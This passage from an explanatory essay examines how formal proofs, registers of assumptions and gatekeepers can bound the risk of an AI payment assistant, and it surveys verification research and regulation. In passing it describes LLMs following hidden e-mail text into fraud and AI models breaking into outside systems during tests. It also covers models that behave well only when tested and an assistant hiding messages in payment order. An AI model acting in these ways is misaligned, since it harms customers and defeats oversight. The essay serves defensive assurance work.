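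The researchers also read a year of bug reports for four unverified distributed systems and found 12 bugs in the protocols. They warn against comparing the totals, because those systems are much larger and have far more users. Three prototypes are a small sample, but tests of a verified compiler showed a similar pattern.

*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) reports more than 325 bugs across 11 compilers, found by generating random programs, translating each one with several compilers and comparing the results. One of the 11 was CompCert, which has a proof that its translation preserves the meaning of the program.

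"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" reports six bugs in CompCert's front end, which reads the source program and had no proof at the time. All six made CompCert produce wrong code without warning. Two more bugs came from its model of the PowerPC processor, which omitted the 16-bit limit on a number in an instruction. The assembler rejected the faulty instructions, so neither bug silently produced a wrong program. CompCert also crashed in a handful of cases.

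Yang and colleagues found no bugs in CompCert's verified middle part, which optimises the code, after about six years of processor time. They found 49 bugs in the corresponding part of GCC and 75 in that of LLVM, both unverified compilers. CompCert's main developer responded by extending the proof to more of the front end.

### The Wi-Fi handshake

When a phone joins a Wi-Fi network protected by the WPA2 standard, the phone and the router exchange four messages to agree on an encryption key. Researchers proved this handshake secure in 2005, and nobody found a weakness in it until 2017. Vanhoef, in *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, describes the attack that he and Frank Piessens then discovered, known as KRACK:

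1. The phone receives the third message, installs the key and confirms this with the fourth message.
2. The attacker blocks the fourth message.
3. The router receives no confirmation, so it sends the third message again.
4. The phone installs the same key again, which resets the counter that makes the encryption of each packet different.
5. The phone encrypts new packets with counter values it has already used, and the attacker can exploit the repetition to decrypt them.

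The attack does not contradict the proof, which established that the key stays secret and that the phone and router are who they claim to be. Both remain true throughout the attack. Vanhoef explains that the proof did not model when the phone installs the key, so it could not cover a phone that installs it twice. Windows and iOS were not vulnerable to this version of the attack because they violated the standard by ignoring the repeated message, but they were vulnerable to a related attack on the key for group messages.

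The bank's model may have a similar omission, because it assumes that each confirmation arrives exactly once. If the real network loses the gate's acknowledgement, the approver's software may send the confirmation again. A gate that releases a payment for every confirmation it receives would then pay the plumber twice.

Repairing WPA2 without a better model was difficult. Vanhoef and Piessens suggested countermeasures in 2017 and argued informally that they would work. The IEEE, which maintains the standard, adopted a slightly different countermeasure. In 2018 the two researchers found ways around both. Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020), in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11’s WPA2*, then built the first model detailed enough to show the attacks. It includes repeated messages, key renewal and a power-saving mode that an attacker can use even though it looks irrelevant to security. It also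 drops Dolev and Yao's assumption of perfect encryption and lets the attacker exploit a repeated counter value.

Cremers and colleagues first ran the model without countermeasures and confirmed that the known attacks appeared. They then proved that certain later countermeasures stop those attacks. The bank can run the same check on each of its past frauds by removing from the model the safeguard that would have stopped it. If the fraud is still impossible in the model, the model leaves out something the fraudster used.

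### The assumptions that seL4 publishes

Few projects list their assumptions as openly as seL4 does in *What the Proofs Assume*. The right-hand column gives an example of how each assumption could fail.

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The hand-written assembly code is correct (about 340 lines on ARM processors) | A mistake in the steps for entering or leaving the kernel |
| The hardware works as the model predicts | Tampering, overheating, or a cosmic ray that changes a bit in memory |
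| The code that manages caches and address translation is correct | The processor uses an outdated address |
| The boot code starts the kernel in the right state (about 1,200 lines) | The kernel starts with the wrong access rights |
| The proof includes every condition needed for the kernel's own memory accesses | The developers overlooked one, which the proof checker would not notice |
| Devices with direct access to memory behave properly | A network card overwrites part of the kernel |
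| The hardware model includes every channel through which information can leak | Programs learn secrets by measuring time |

The developers know that the last assumption is false. Processors keep recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache, which programs often share. A spying program can fill the cache with its own data, wait while another program runs, and then measure how long it takes to read that data back. Slow reads reveal which parts of the cache the other program used, and which parts it uses can depend on a secret such as an encryption key. The seL4 model covers where the kernel stores information but not how long operations take.

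The confidentiality proof is still valid, but it shows only that secrets do not leak through the channels in the model. The proofs of functional correctness (the code does what its specification requires) and integrity (a program cannot change data without permission) do not assume that the model includes every channel, so timing leaks do not affect them. If a bank records which assumptions each claim depends on, it can work out which claims are no longer supported when an assumption fails.

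seL4's developers regard the list as a strength. A reviewer who wants to trust the kernel can check a few short, specific points instead of many thousands of lines of code. The developers also assume that the underlying logic is consistent and that the proof assistant checked the proof correctly, but they consider the assumptions in the table much more likely to cause trouble. The results of Fonseca and colleagues support this, since the serious tool bugs they found were all outside the part of the verifier that reasons about proofs.

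### Verified aircraft under expert attack

The best evidence that verified components can withstand real attackers comes from High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme at DARPA, the US military's research agency. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes how its engineers rebuilt the software of several vehicles, including a small quadcopter and an unmanned Boeing helicopter. A "Red Team" of professional penetration testers then tried to break in. They had six weeks for each attempt and full access to the source code and design documents, but no physical access to the vehicle.

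Before the engineers rebuilt the vehicles, the Red Team found serious vulnerabilities in every one. It could take over the quadcopter in flight, for example, and crash its operator's computer. The engineers replaced much of the quadcopter's software with code written in a language that rules out memory errors. They also proved that it discards every message that is malformed or lacks valid credentials. After 16 months of this work, the Red Team could not break in.

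For the next test, the engineers added an ordinary, unverified camera program running on Linux. They used seL4 to divide the computer into two partitions, with the camera program in one and the security-critical code, including the radio link to the ground, in the other. They then gave the Red Team administrator rights inside the camera's partition. The Red Team destroyed the camera program during a flight of the quadcopter, but the aircraft kept flying normally. In six weeks, the Red Team found no way to escape the partition or disrupt the vehicles.

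The bank could design its system to treat the LLM like the camera program, as a component that an attacker may already control. The result is encouraging for such a design, because these attackers knew the code and started from inside. But the engineers both changed the architecture and added proofs, so we can't tell from the test how much of the improvement came from the proofs. The Red Team was also bound by the proofs' threat model, but a fraudster would not be bound by the bank's. The team could not attack the hardware, and Fisher and colleagues note that jamming can still keep messages from reaching the quadcopter.

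Isolation also fails when nobody has checked it, as happened with the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had also got into other organisations' real systems during tests.

### A register of assumptions

The bank can keep a register of its assumptions. To fill it, an engineer starts with the connecting code, where most of the bugs in the three distributed systems were, and lists everything the gate receives from outside the proof: requests, confirmations, the time, the stored ledger and replies from the payment network. For each item, the engineer asks what would happen if it arrived twice, late, in pieces, out of order or not at all.

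Fonseca and colleagues automated much of this. They connected small test programs directly to Verdi's unverified code, leaving out the verified part. Another program duplicated and reordered messages, interrupted disk writes and produced false error reports. They tested IronFleet's specification with deliberate faults, using a tool that disables random pieces of code and reruns the proof. Finding the gap about duplicate requests took an average of 18 attempts for one function and 8,015 for another. Together with simple checks of the verifiers, these tests detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

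Each assumption in the register needs an owner, a test, a sign that would reveal a breach, and a decision about what then happens to the claim. Five rows for the bank might look like this:

| Assumption | Owner | Test before launch | Sign of a breach | What happens to the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money leaves only through the gate | Head of payments | Try every other route with the assistant's access rights | A payment in the bank's accounts with no entry in the gate's log | The bank withdraws the £500 limit and stops the assistant until it has closed the route |
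| Every confirmation comes from the approver | Login security team | Try to confirm a payment with a stolen password | A confirmation from an unknown device or during the approver's holiday | The gate stops accepting confirmations; the limit on unapproved payments still holds |
| The gate's clock is right | Server team | Change the clock on a test copy | A difference of more than a minute from two outside clocks | The 30-day limit lapses; the gate holds all payments until the team has checked the ledger |
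| The running gate is the verified version | Release manager | Rebuild the program from the verified code and compare | The running program's digital fingerprint has changed | All claims about the gate lapse until the bank restores the verified version |
| The key that signs confirmations stays secret | Head of security | Try known timing attacks in a laboratory | None | The bank states the assumption in its claim and adds a limit that does not depend on the key |

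The clock is easy to overlook. If a faulty update sets it forward by 31 days, every payment drops out of the 30-day total at once and another £500 can leave each account.

Each assumption needs an owner because the people who can break it have often never seen the proof. A programmer who sets up an overnight batch job in March has no reason to know that a proof from January assumed there was no such job. If the head of payments owns the assumption and must sign off on every new payment route, someone who knows about the assumption will review the job before it runs.

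The bank should fill in the last column before launch. During an incident, a manager will be under pressure to keep payments moving and may decide that the assumption was never very important.

### When nothing would reveal a breach

The fifth assumption concerns the digital signature that the gate uses to recognise a genuine confirmation. The approver's software makes this signature with a secret key. If another program learns the key by timing the processor, as in the cache attack, the gate's log will not show the theft, and a fraudster's forged confirmations will look exactly like real ones. A customer may eventually complain about a missing payment, but the bank would then probably suspect the approver.

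Since the bank cannot monitor this assumption, it can only make the assumption more plausible and depend on it less. Keeping the key on a separate device, where no other program runs, rules out spying through a shared cache. The bank could also set a second limit on all payments, confirmed or not, of for instance £5,000 from each account in any 24 hours. Someone with the stolen key could then take at most £15,000 from an account in three days. This limit is a backup claim of the kind Strigini recommends, though it still depends on the gate's clock being right and on every payment going through the gate.

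Even for the other four rows, the absence of an alarm may mean only that the monitor has failed. If the nightly comparison between the bank's accounts and the gate's log crashes, it reports no mismatches, just as it would if every payment matched. The tool that accepted every IronFleet program had the same flaw. The comparison should report a positive result, such as "14,212 payments, all matched", and the bank should treat a missing report as a breach. Staff can also trigger each alarm deliberately, for example by sending a £1 payment that bypasses the gate, to check whether anyone responds.

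Monitoring also detects a breach only after a delay. If the comparison runs nightly, money could leave by another route for almost a day before anyone noticed. The bank can claim only that either the limit holds or it will discover the breach within about 24 hours, and its risk model should include what a fraudster could take in that time.

### What to prove again after a change

A proof covers the verified version of the system, and the bank's system will change often. How much work has to be repeated depends on what changed.

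| Change | Prove again | Test or measure again |
|---|---|---|
| New LLM with the same tools and access rights | Nothing about the gate | The failure rates of the LLM and the approver; other routes for payments |
| New tool for the assistant | The gate's properties, if the tool adds a new kind of request | The same, plus the connection between the tool and the gate |
| Retrained e-mail filter | Every property of the filter | The failure rates of the filter, the LLM and the approver |
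| New version of the gate | The gate's properties | The connecting code |
| New processor or operating system | Any property proved for the compiled program or the old platform | The clock, the storage and resistance to timing attacks |

Whenever a failure rate changes, the bank also has to rerun the risk calculation, which takes little time once it has the new rates.

The gate's proof covers any LLM, but the filter's proofs depend on the network's particular weights, so they no longer apply after retraining changes them. A proof may also not apply on new hardware. The properties proved for seL4 differ between processors and configurations, so a bank that moves its software to another machine has to check which of them still apply.

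Changing the LLM may change the approver's failure rate even if the approver is the same person, because he sees only the payments the LLM prepares and the summaries it writes. Suppose a new LLM follows hidden text in 10% of cases instead of 5%. If the bank updates only this figure, its estimate of the yearly chance of a fraud through hidden text rises from 2% to about 4%, again assuming independent safeguards and e-mails. But if the new LLM also writes more convincing summaries, so that the approver confirms 4% of the fraudulent payments instead of 2%, the true chance is nearly 8%.

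A more capable LLM may also break an assumption that held for the old one. Suppose the assistant always had permission to write to the batch file, but the old LLM never discovered the file. Tests with the old LLM would have found no payments outside the gate, but the new LLM might find the file and make some. The bank should therefore test the access rights directly by trying to write to the file.

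All this depends on the bank knowing when something has changed. If the bank rents the LLM, the supplier may update the model without changing its name. The contract should therefore fix the version and require notice before any update, and the register should include a sixth row, "the supplier runs the version we tested".

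## Guarantees for general-purpose AI systems

The bank can prove something useful about its assistant because requesting a payment is the only dangerous thing the assistant can do. Suppose the bank now offers a general financial assistant that compares insurers online, argues with suppliers by e-mail, and advises customers on pensions and loans. The payment gate still limits what the assistant can spend, but it doesn't prevent the assistant from talking a customer into a ruinous loan. To prove that the assistant never harms the customer, the bank would have to include everyone the assistant can write to in its model of the environment.

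*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) argues that AI systems in safety-critical uses need quantitative guarantees, and that such guarantees could eventually cover very general systems. Its 17 authors include Seshia, Wing and Clark Barrett, a co-developer of Reluplex. They do not think tests alone are enough. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. A system that recognises a test might also behave well only during the test.

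### World model, specification and verifier

The proposal has three components. The world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier shows that the AI, or each of its outputs, satisfies the specification in the world model. Nobody has to understand the AI, because its outputs take effect only after the verifier approves them. Researchers often call this checkpoint a gatekeeper.

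The bank's payment gate is a simple gatekeeper, but its proof covers only outputs, in this case which payments leave the bank. Proving an outcome, such as that the customer is not harmed, requires a model of what follows from a payment, a letter or a piece of advice.

Dalrymple and colleagues call a system "guaranteed safe" if these components produce a quantitative guarantee for it and three conditions hold:

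- the specification expresses the risks that society accepts, ideally after public deliberation;
- the verifier shows, by a proof, a bound on a probability or something comparable, that the system meets the specification in the world model;
- the world model covers every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, overstates what could happen.

This definition is broader than the name suggests because it also admits an estimate that approaches a correct bound with more computing time. Such an estimate can still be badly wrong when the system launches, just as value iteration can be if it stops too early.

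The proposal grades each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The table gives the lowest and highest levels of each scale and some of the levels between them.

| Component | Lowest level | Some levels in between | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | None; the assumptions lie hidden in the training data | 1: a trained black-box simulator; 3: causal models with probabilities that experts have fully audited; 4: models with a proof that they soundly simplify physical laws | No model needed, because the property holds in every possible world |
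| Specification (0–7) | None | 2: plain-language rules that a black-box AI interprets; 3: hand-written rules for limited properties; 6: hand-written rules for comprehensive safety | Everything that people might want, in every context |
| Verifier (0–10) | No quantitative guarantee | 1: improvised tests; 4: automated search for failures; 8: a known limit on what a finite search has left uncovered; 9: a sound bound on the probability of failure | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

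The bank's payment assistant scores fairly well on these scales. Its specification is at level 3, its risk model would reach level 3 once experts had audited it, and its verifier is at level 9 because it produces a sound bound. Dalrymple and colleagues think strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above.

The general assistant could use the same verifier, but "never harms the customer" requires a specification at level 6 or 7. The bank might choose something easier to measure, such as "the customer's savings never fall". An assistant pursuing this target could leave the rent unpaid to protect the savings. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

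### Allowing for errors in the model

The world model should represent both Bayesian uncertainty, which comes with probabilities (such as a 5% chance that the LLM follows hidden text), and Knightian uncertainty, for which nobody can justify a probability. To model people, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing a set of possible behaviours and requiring the verifier to prove the property for each one.

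Allowing every possible human reaction in the model works well for the bank's approver. He can confirm or reject any payment for any reason, and a limit of £5,000 a day on all payments still holds. But if the general assistant is about to send the customer a letter, the possible reactions include one in which he sells his house and gives away the money. The verifier therefore has to reject the letter, and every other letter for the same reason. It can approve a letter only if somebody rules out some reactions, which requires a theory of how text affects people.

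The guarantee should also become weaker when the model is less reliable. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula. If the verifier has proved a property over n steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, the property holds in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε at 0.0001, the formula (1 − ε)^n guarantees a 98% chance of no errors over 200 steps but only 37% over 10,000, which a busy general assistant might take in a week. This bound holds only if the error probability at each step stays below ε given that every earlier step was correct. If ε only limits the error probability at each step considered separately, the guaranteed probability is 1 − nε, which is still 98% for 200 steps but zero for 10,000. Both bounds require someone to justify ε, and that justification has to account for the errors nobody has noticed, which matter most.

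One remedy in the proposal is to approve a system for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or switch to a safe mode. A hundred periods of 100 steps still add up to 10,000 steps, so short periods help only if somebody learns between them whether the model fits. Another remedy is a runtime monitor that checks for signs that the model is wrong and, if it finds any, switches to a trustworthy backup system, much like the Simplex architecture. Monitoring suits harms that give some warning and leave time to stop, unlike bad pension advice, which may show no sign of trouble for twenty years.

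### Models that nobody has

One of the proposal's examples is an AI system that screens orders for synthetic DNA. It would reject any sequence that could help produce a pathogen or a toxin, and accept the useful ones. Its world model would describe how the structure of a molecule relates to disease.

Critics object that biology is far from having such a model. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and an infection can last for years. Even a perfect theory would need data to start from. When Google scientists mapped about a millionth of a human brain in 2024, the result took up 1.4 petabytes. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that physics alone does not supply.

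Society is probably harder to model than biology. Whether a message misleads people depends on who reads it and what they already believe. A genuine photograph can mislead if somebody posts it with the wrong date, which the verifier cannot predict.

Part of this dispute is about which property to prove. Dalrymple and colleagues also mention a more modest guarantee, that a machine provably cannot synthesise *certain* pathogens. Ordinary software can compare each order with a list, and an engineer could prove that the software never approves anything on it. The objections about cells and bodies apply to the much broader claim that the machine never makes anything harmful. The modest proof would be worth having, but it would not cover a pathogen newly designed by an AI, because that pathogen would not be on the list.

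For the larger claim, supporters argue that the model could rule out an illness without having to predict one. To infect someone, a virus has to enter a cell, which requires one of its proteins to interact with a protein on the cell's surface. A program could check every such pair in a simulated patch of cell membrane, without simulating a body. If no pair lets the virus in, it cannot infect people. The check would also reject some useful gene therapies, because they have to enter cells too.

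This makes the problem much smaller and shows that the critics' demand for a simulation of the whole body was too strong. But each check still needs a protein model with a proven limit on its error, and the list of surface proteins has to be complete for every person. The property also does not cover toxins or crop diseases. The supporters accept that the whole scheme is beyond current capabilities.

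Supporters of formal guarantees recommend them for electricity grids, supply chains and other systems that science already describes well. They do not consider the approach promising for making chatbots safe, because natural language is too open a domain. They also do not consider it promising for problems that depend on what particular individuals do. Critics complain that supporters discuss very general AI systems when explaining why guarantees matter, but much narrower ones when explaining why guarantees are feasible. The complaint is largely fair, because a guarantee for the grid might protect it even from a hostile AI but would not cover an assistant that manipulates its users.

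Dalrymple and colleagues also defend world models in general. They argue that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. This is an advantage because people can dispute an assumption only if they can see it. They add that an AI that can reliably carry out dangerous plans must be able to predict the world, so accurate models must be possible. This argument is weaker because a guarantee has to cover every path, while an attacker needs to find only one that works. For example, a fraudster can send the same letter to a million people without being able to predict who will reply.

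### Whether a world model only moves the problem

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) says he likes formal verification and wants it among the methods used for safety, but he thinks many papers claim too much for it. He maintains Hypothesis, a widely used tool that tests programs against stated properties. He says that proving synthetic DNA is safe for humans would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

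He also argues that even a small language model has far too many weights to reason about. Experience with network verifiers supports him, but the objection does not apply to this proposal, which checks what the AI produces, not its weights.

His more serious objection is that a world model only moves the problem, because someone still has to convince him that the model matches reality. He would rather that person spent the time on threat modelling directly. For a bounded system, formal modelling and threat modelling help each other. For example, a more detailed formal model of the Wi-Fi handshake let researchers reproduce the known attacks and test the repairs. For the general assistant, he is probably right, because nearly all the work would lie in finding out how it could harm people, and a proof at the end would add little.

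Hatfield-Dodds considers a third idea, using AI only to write verified software and not deploying general AI at all. He expects companies to keep using machine learning because it will still outperform such software at some tasks. A tool also becomes an agent when someone repeatedly asks it for the best next action and passes each answer to a robot. A gatekeeper can help if it checks every action, regardless of who or what proposed it, but this requires a point that all actions pass through.

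Even correct outputs can carry a hidden message. If the assistant may pay ten bills in any order, it can choose from over 3.6 million orders, and its choice could encode about 21 bits of information for an accomplice. Supporters of the proposal suggest proving that an answer is the only correct one, so that the AI can only give it or decline. The bank could do this for the bills by requiring the earliest due date first, with ties in order of account number, but no such rule identifies a single correct wording for a letter.

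### Predicting the world and bounding it

The world models that AI developers now train for robots and self-driving cars usually do not supply the missing component, as Zou (2026) explains in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*. These models learn which events tend to follow which, and can do this very well, but they usually do not include their own assumptions, the limits of their uncertainty or the conditions under which they apply.

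Suppose a customer has £3,000 in her account, and the assistant is deciding how much of it to invest. A learned model predicts that she will spend £1,800 next month, and its predictions have been within £50 in most months. The assistant therefore proposes to invest £1,000. A second model contains only two facts: her fixed payments come to £1,500, and the bank blocks her card once she has spent £1,000 in a month. If money can leave the account in no other way, she can spend at most £2,500, so the assistant may invest at most £500.

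The second model is a poor forecast, £700 too high in a normal month. But if she plans with it, she still has enough money when her boiler breaks and she spends up to the card's limit. With the first model, she would be £500 short. The bound holds because the bank enforces the card limit. Engineers often obtain bounds by restricting part of the world until a simple model of it is correct. Nobody can set a comparable limit on what a customer might come to believe after a month of conversations with an assistant.

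A good forecast can also fail when somebody acts on it. Zou's example is a model that has learned that poor visibility goes with more collisions, although a safety engineer needs to know how worsening visibility affects the car's safety. At the bank, payments with long summaries might rarely be fraudulent, because established suppliers have a long history to summarise. A learned model could use this to predict fraud quite well, but making the summaries longer would not prevent any fraud, and a fraudster could ask for a long one.

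Learned models could still be part of a guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues describe systems that keep many causal theories, weight them by how well they fit the data, and take the less likely ones into account. More computing time brings such a system closer to the right conclusions from its data, but does not supply data about kinds of events that nobody has recorded.

### What researchers agree on

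In April 2025, more than 100 participants from 11 countries met in Singapore to agree on research priorities. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) concludes that quantitative and formal methods cannot yet give strong assurance about how frontier systems behave. This conclusion comes not only from sceptics, since the planning committee included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, who all co-wrote the guaranteed-safe proposal. The paper still lists guaranteed safety by design as a research direction. The targets it names for formal proof are AI-written code, the software around an AI and the measures that contain it.

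Some theorists go further and call the larger aim impossible, often citing Rice's theorem. The theorem implies that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program's behaviour has a given non-trivial property. It does not prevent proofs about particular programs, such as the payment gate. A gatekeeper can also refuse any output it fails to verify, so the theorem limits how many harmless outputs it can approve but does not make its approvals unsound.

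Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, reports that even simplified forms of the problem of a system verifying its own meaning are NP-complete. Verifying ReLU networks in general is also NP-complete, yet researchers have verified the aircraft networks. Young also uses information theory to argue that any specification of an ambiguous concept from outside the system must be incomplete. This is a bigger problem for the general assistant, because "harm" seems to be such a concept.

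### How ARIA's programme changed

ARIA, the British research agency, has put the proposal into practice on a larger scale than any other project described so far. *Safeguarded AI: constructing guaranteed safety* (Dalrymple, 2024) sets out the agency's plan. The programme aimed to show that frontier AI can do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and to use that success to help build political agreement that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers.

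In November 2025, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* announced a change of course. Frontier AI had advanced so quickly that ARIA no longer saw much point in training specialised systems to use its tools. Ammann, who co-wrote the original proposal and now directs the programme, gave the details in May 2026 in a new thesis, also called *Safeguarded AI*. ARIA cancelled the machine-learning area and moved its £18 million to tools for modelling and proof. It also judged timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely, and turned to making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

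ARIA dropped the specialised AI because general models had improved, and better models should make proofs easier to produce. The cancellation is not evidence that guarantees are impossible, because nobody had built a gatekeeper for the open world and found that it failed.

The judgement about international agreement is a political forecast, but if it is correct, the original plan offers much less protection. A gatekeeper restrains only the AI systems that have to pass through it. If one country requires gatekeepers and another does not, an AI in the second country can act without one.

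The choice of cybersecurity fits the critics' diagnosis, since engineers can describe software far more exactly than a body or a society. The HACMS proofs, which Ammann cites as evidence that the approach can work, were also about software. Her thesis still includes plans to extend the method to power grids, medical devices and other physical systems. But it suggests that verification of scientific models of epidemics, the climate or the economy may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness. A consistent model of an epidemic can still be wrong, so it could not support a guarantee about how many people will fall ill.

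Critics predicted in 2024 that AI would speed up the proofs much sooner than the modelling. Claude's proofs that programs do not crash support the prediction about proofs, and the new thesis is compatible with the one about modelling. As AI takes over the search for proofs, Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit. The programme is developing tools to help these auditors by finding hidden assumptions and surprising cases. It runs until the end of 2027, so it has had little time to show how far such tools can extend its work beyond software.

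Even when the model is good, a buyer who receives a valid proof about a DNA synthesiser may be unable to tell whether the machine on his bench is the one the proof describes. The machine could have a manufacturing fault or a hidden modification. Supporters reply that cryptographic signatures can tie a proof to a particular system, and FlashProve shows that something similar is possible for a language model's replies. For a physical machine, the signature is only as trustworthy as the hardware that produces it, so somebody still has to inspect the hardware or make tampering detectable. Ammann lists this among the programme's open problems, with the example of a regulator deciding whether to accept a vendor's proof.

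## Judging a proof submitted as regulatory evidence

Aviation regulators have had rules for accepting a vendor's proof since 2011. Before they certify an aircraft, its software has to meet a long list of objectives in a standard called DO-178C. The previous version, DO-178B, worded some objectives in terms of tests, and *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (2011), a set of slides about the new rules, lists this as an obstacle to getting credit for a proof. A company could still submit a proof, but had to justify it as an alternative method. According to NASA, DO-333, RTCA's *Formal Methods Supplement to DO-178C and DO-278A* (2011), removed that extra step.

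### What aviation asks of a proof

"Credit" means the regulator counts the proof towards a particular objective, such as showing that a piece of code meets its requirements. A company cannot get credit for proving the aircraft safe.

The method must be sound, meaning that it never declares a false property true. *Relation to safety standards*, a page by AbsInt, which sells verification tools, quotes the rule that an analysis must be sound to count as formal. Several of the network verifiers that Szász and colleagues fooled with backdoors would fail this test unless their makers limited the claim to the network as a mathematical function. The applicant must also write the property in a notation with an exact mathematical meaning, and state and justify every assumption, such as those about the computer or the range of the inputs.

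If a proof replaces the tests of a component, the applicant must also show that the set of requirements is complete and that the code does nothing beyond them. The bank's first rule, which required approval for each payment over £500, would have been found incomplete if anyone had considered forty payments of £499, none of which needed approval. The applicant must still run some tests on the real computer, whatever they have proved.

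The verification tool needs its own assessment, because a faulty tool can pass faulty software. NASA funded a study of soundness problems in three kinds of tool and a simulated approval of two tool sets. It also funded three case studies that apply theorem proving, model checking and a method of computing sound bounds to the same kind of flight guidance system.

Moy (2017), in *Formal program verification in avionics certification*, reported that five years after the new rules, DO-333, came out, no avionics project had acknowledged using them, mainly because there was no general agreement on how to apply them. He worked for a company that sells verification tools, so he had no reason to understate their use. In 2020 the industry was still working out details such as how a proof can earn credit for the compiled program, which is the subject of FAS's *Formal Methods Objectives for Executable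 Object Code* (2020). AI assessors will probably also need worked examples before they can apply a general rule that permits proofs as evidence.

### Precedents for neural networks

The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2, from 2023, covers formal methods for neural networks. It describes how to choose a robustness property, pick a method that suits the network and repeat the analysis over the system's life. One such property is stability, which means that the output stays the same, or nearly the same, throughout a region of inputs. The standard does not specify how large the region must be or how much robustness is enough, so a bank could follow it and still prove something trivial, such as stability over a very small region.

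The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace tried such proofs on a realistic case in their ForMuLA study, also from 2023. Their network uses sensor data to estimate how much longer an aircraft bearing will last. The properties to be proved included that a small disturbance in the sensor data changes the estimate only slightly, and that signs of greater wear never lengthen the estimated life. They found that formal methods could supply evidence for several of EASA's objectives for machine learning, but that large networks and wide input regions were hard for the tools to handle.

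The second property is a good example for an assessor, because an engineer can tell that it ought to hold without ever having seen the network. The bank's filter has few such properties. One candidate is "more signs of fraud never make an e-mail look safer", but nobody can list the signs.

In November 2025, EASA released for comment its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. They cover machine learning that assists people or works alongside them. A proof about a network would be one piece of evidence among many.

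### Who checks the bank

Under Article 43 of the EU's AI Act, most providers of high-risk systems assess their own systems. If the bank's assistant counted as high-risk because of a financial use, the bank would do the assessment, write the technical documentation and sign a declaration of conformity. No outsider would have to look at the proof before launch, though a supervisor could later demand the documentation and restrict the system or order changes. AI in a regulated product goes through the assessment for that product, which often involves an outside body.

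Harmonised standards are meant to make these assessments more predictable. Once the EU has published a standard's reference in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a system meeting the standard also meets the legal requirements it covers. Anyone who disagrees then bears the burden of proof. In January 2026, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald reported in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* that the set of standards was incomplete. The EU later postponed the high-risk duties, partly because of this gap.

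Autischer and colleagues show what a provider can do in the meantime. They rebuilt the facial emotion recogniser from an art installation and assessed it with a catalogue of questions from the German research organisation Fraunhofer. The first attempt failed partly because the data had too little information about people's age and race to assess fairness. Testing during the repairs revealed further problems, including inconsistent performance. The improved system passed on reliability and fairness, the two of the catalogue's six dimensions they examined.

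That pass had no legal force. Emotion recognition belongs to the Act's biometric category, where a provider can assess itself only if it applies harmonised standards or equivalent specifications from the Commission. Otherwise, it needs an outside assessor, called a notified body. A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 would not change this, because that standard covers how an organisation manages its AI and sets no technical requirements for a particular system.

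Because the standards are missing, nobody has settled in advance how much a proof counts as evidence. The bank can include the proof in its technical documentation, but it has to argue separately that the proof is relevant to each duty.

American state rules target the companies that develop the largest models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. The act does not itself require an independent audit. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers both this law and the EU's rules for general-purpose models, is the company's own description of its processes.

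OpenAI also wants Congress to set mandatory requirements and will support state legislation in the meantime, writes Lehane (2026), its head of global affairs, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. Under OpenAI's June 2026 proposal, government evaluators would test the most capable models and recommend safeguards but could not block a release, according to the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to found a standards body by early 2027. None of these measures would produce an audit of the bank's payment gate, though the bank might learn something about its supplier from an audit of the LLM's developer.

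### An assurance case for the bank

An assurance case sets out the whole argument that a system is safe, and a proof settles a few steps in it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides them into claims, evidence, and arguments that explain why the evidence supports the claims. From a review of 112 studies, it lists seven families of evidence, including formal methods, test results, expert judgement and data from operation.

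For the bank, the top claim might be "the assistant is acceptably safe for preparing customers' payments during the next twelve months". The table lists the steps that support it.

| Claim | Evidence | Proved or judged |
|---|---|---|
| The gate's rules cover the harms that matter | Past frauds; reviews by a lawyer and a fraud investigator | Judged |
| The gate never breaks its rules, in the model | Machine-checked proof | Proved |
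| The running gate matches the model | Rebuilt program; tests of the connecting code | Partly checked by machine, otherwise judged |
| The proof's assumptions hold | Register of assumptions; alarms; attempts to break in | Judged |
| The failure rates are right | Tests; operating records; expert estimates | Judged, with statistics |
| The risk follows from those rates, in the model | Probabilistic model checking | Proved |
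| The approvers do their job | Observation; test payments; staffing records | Judged |
| The remaining risk is acceptable | The bank's limit on yearly losses | Judged |

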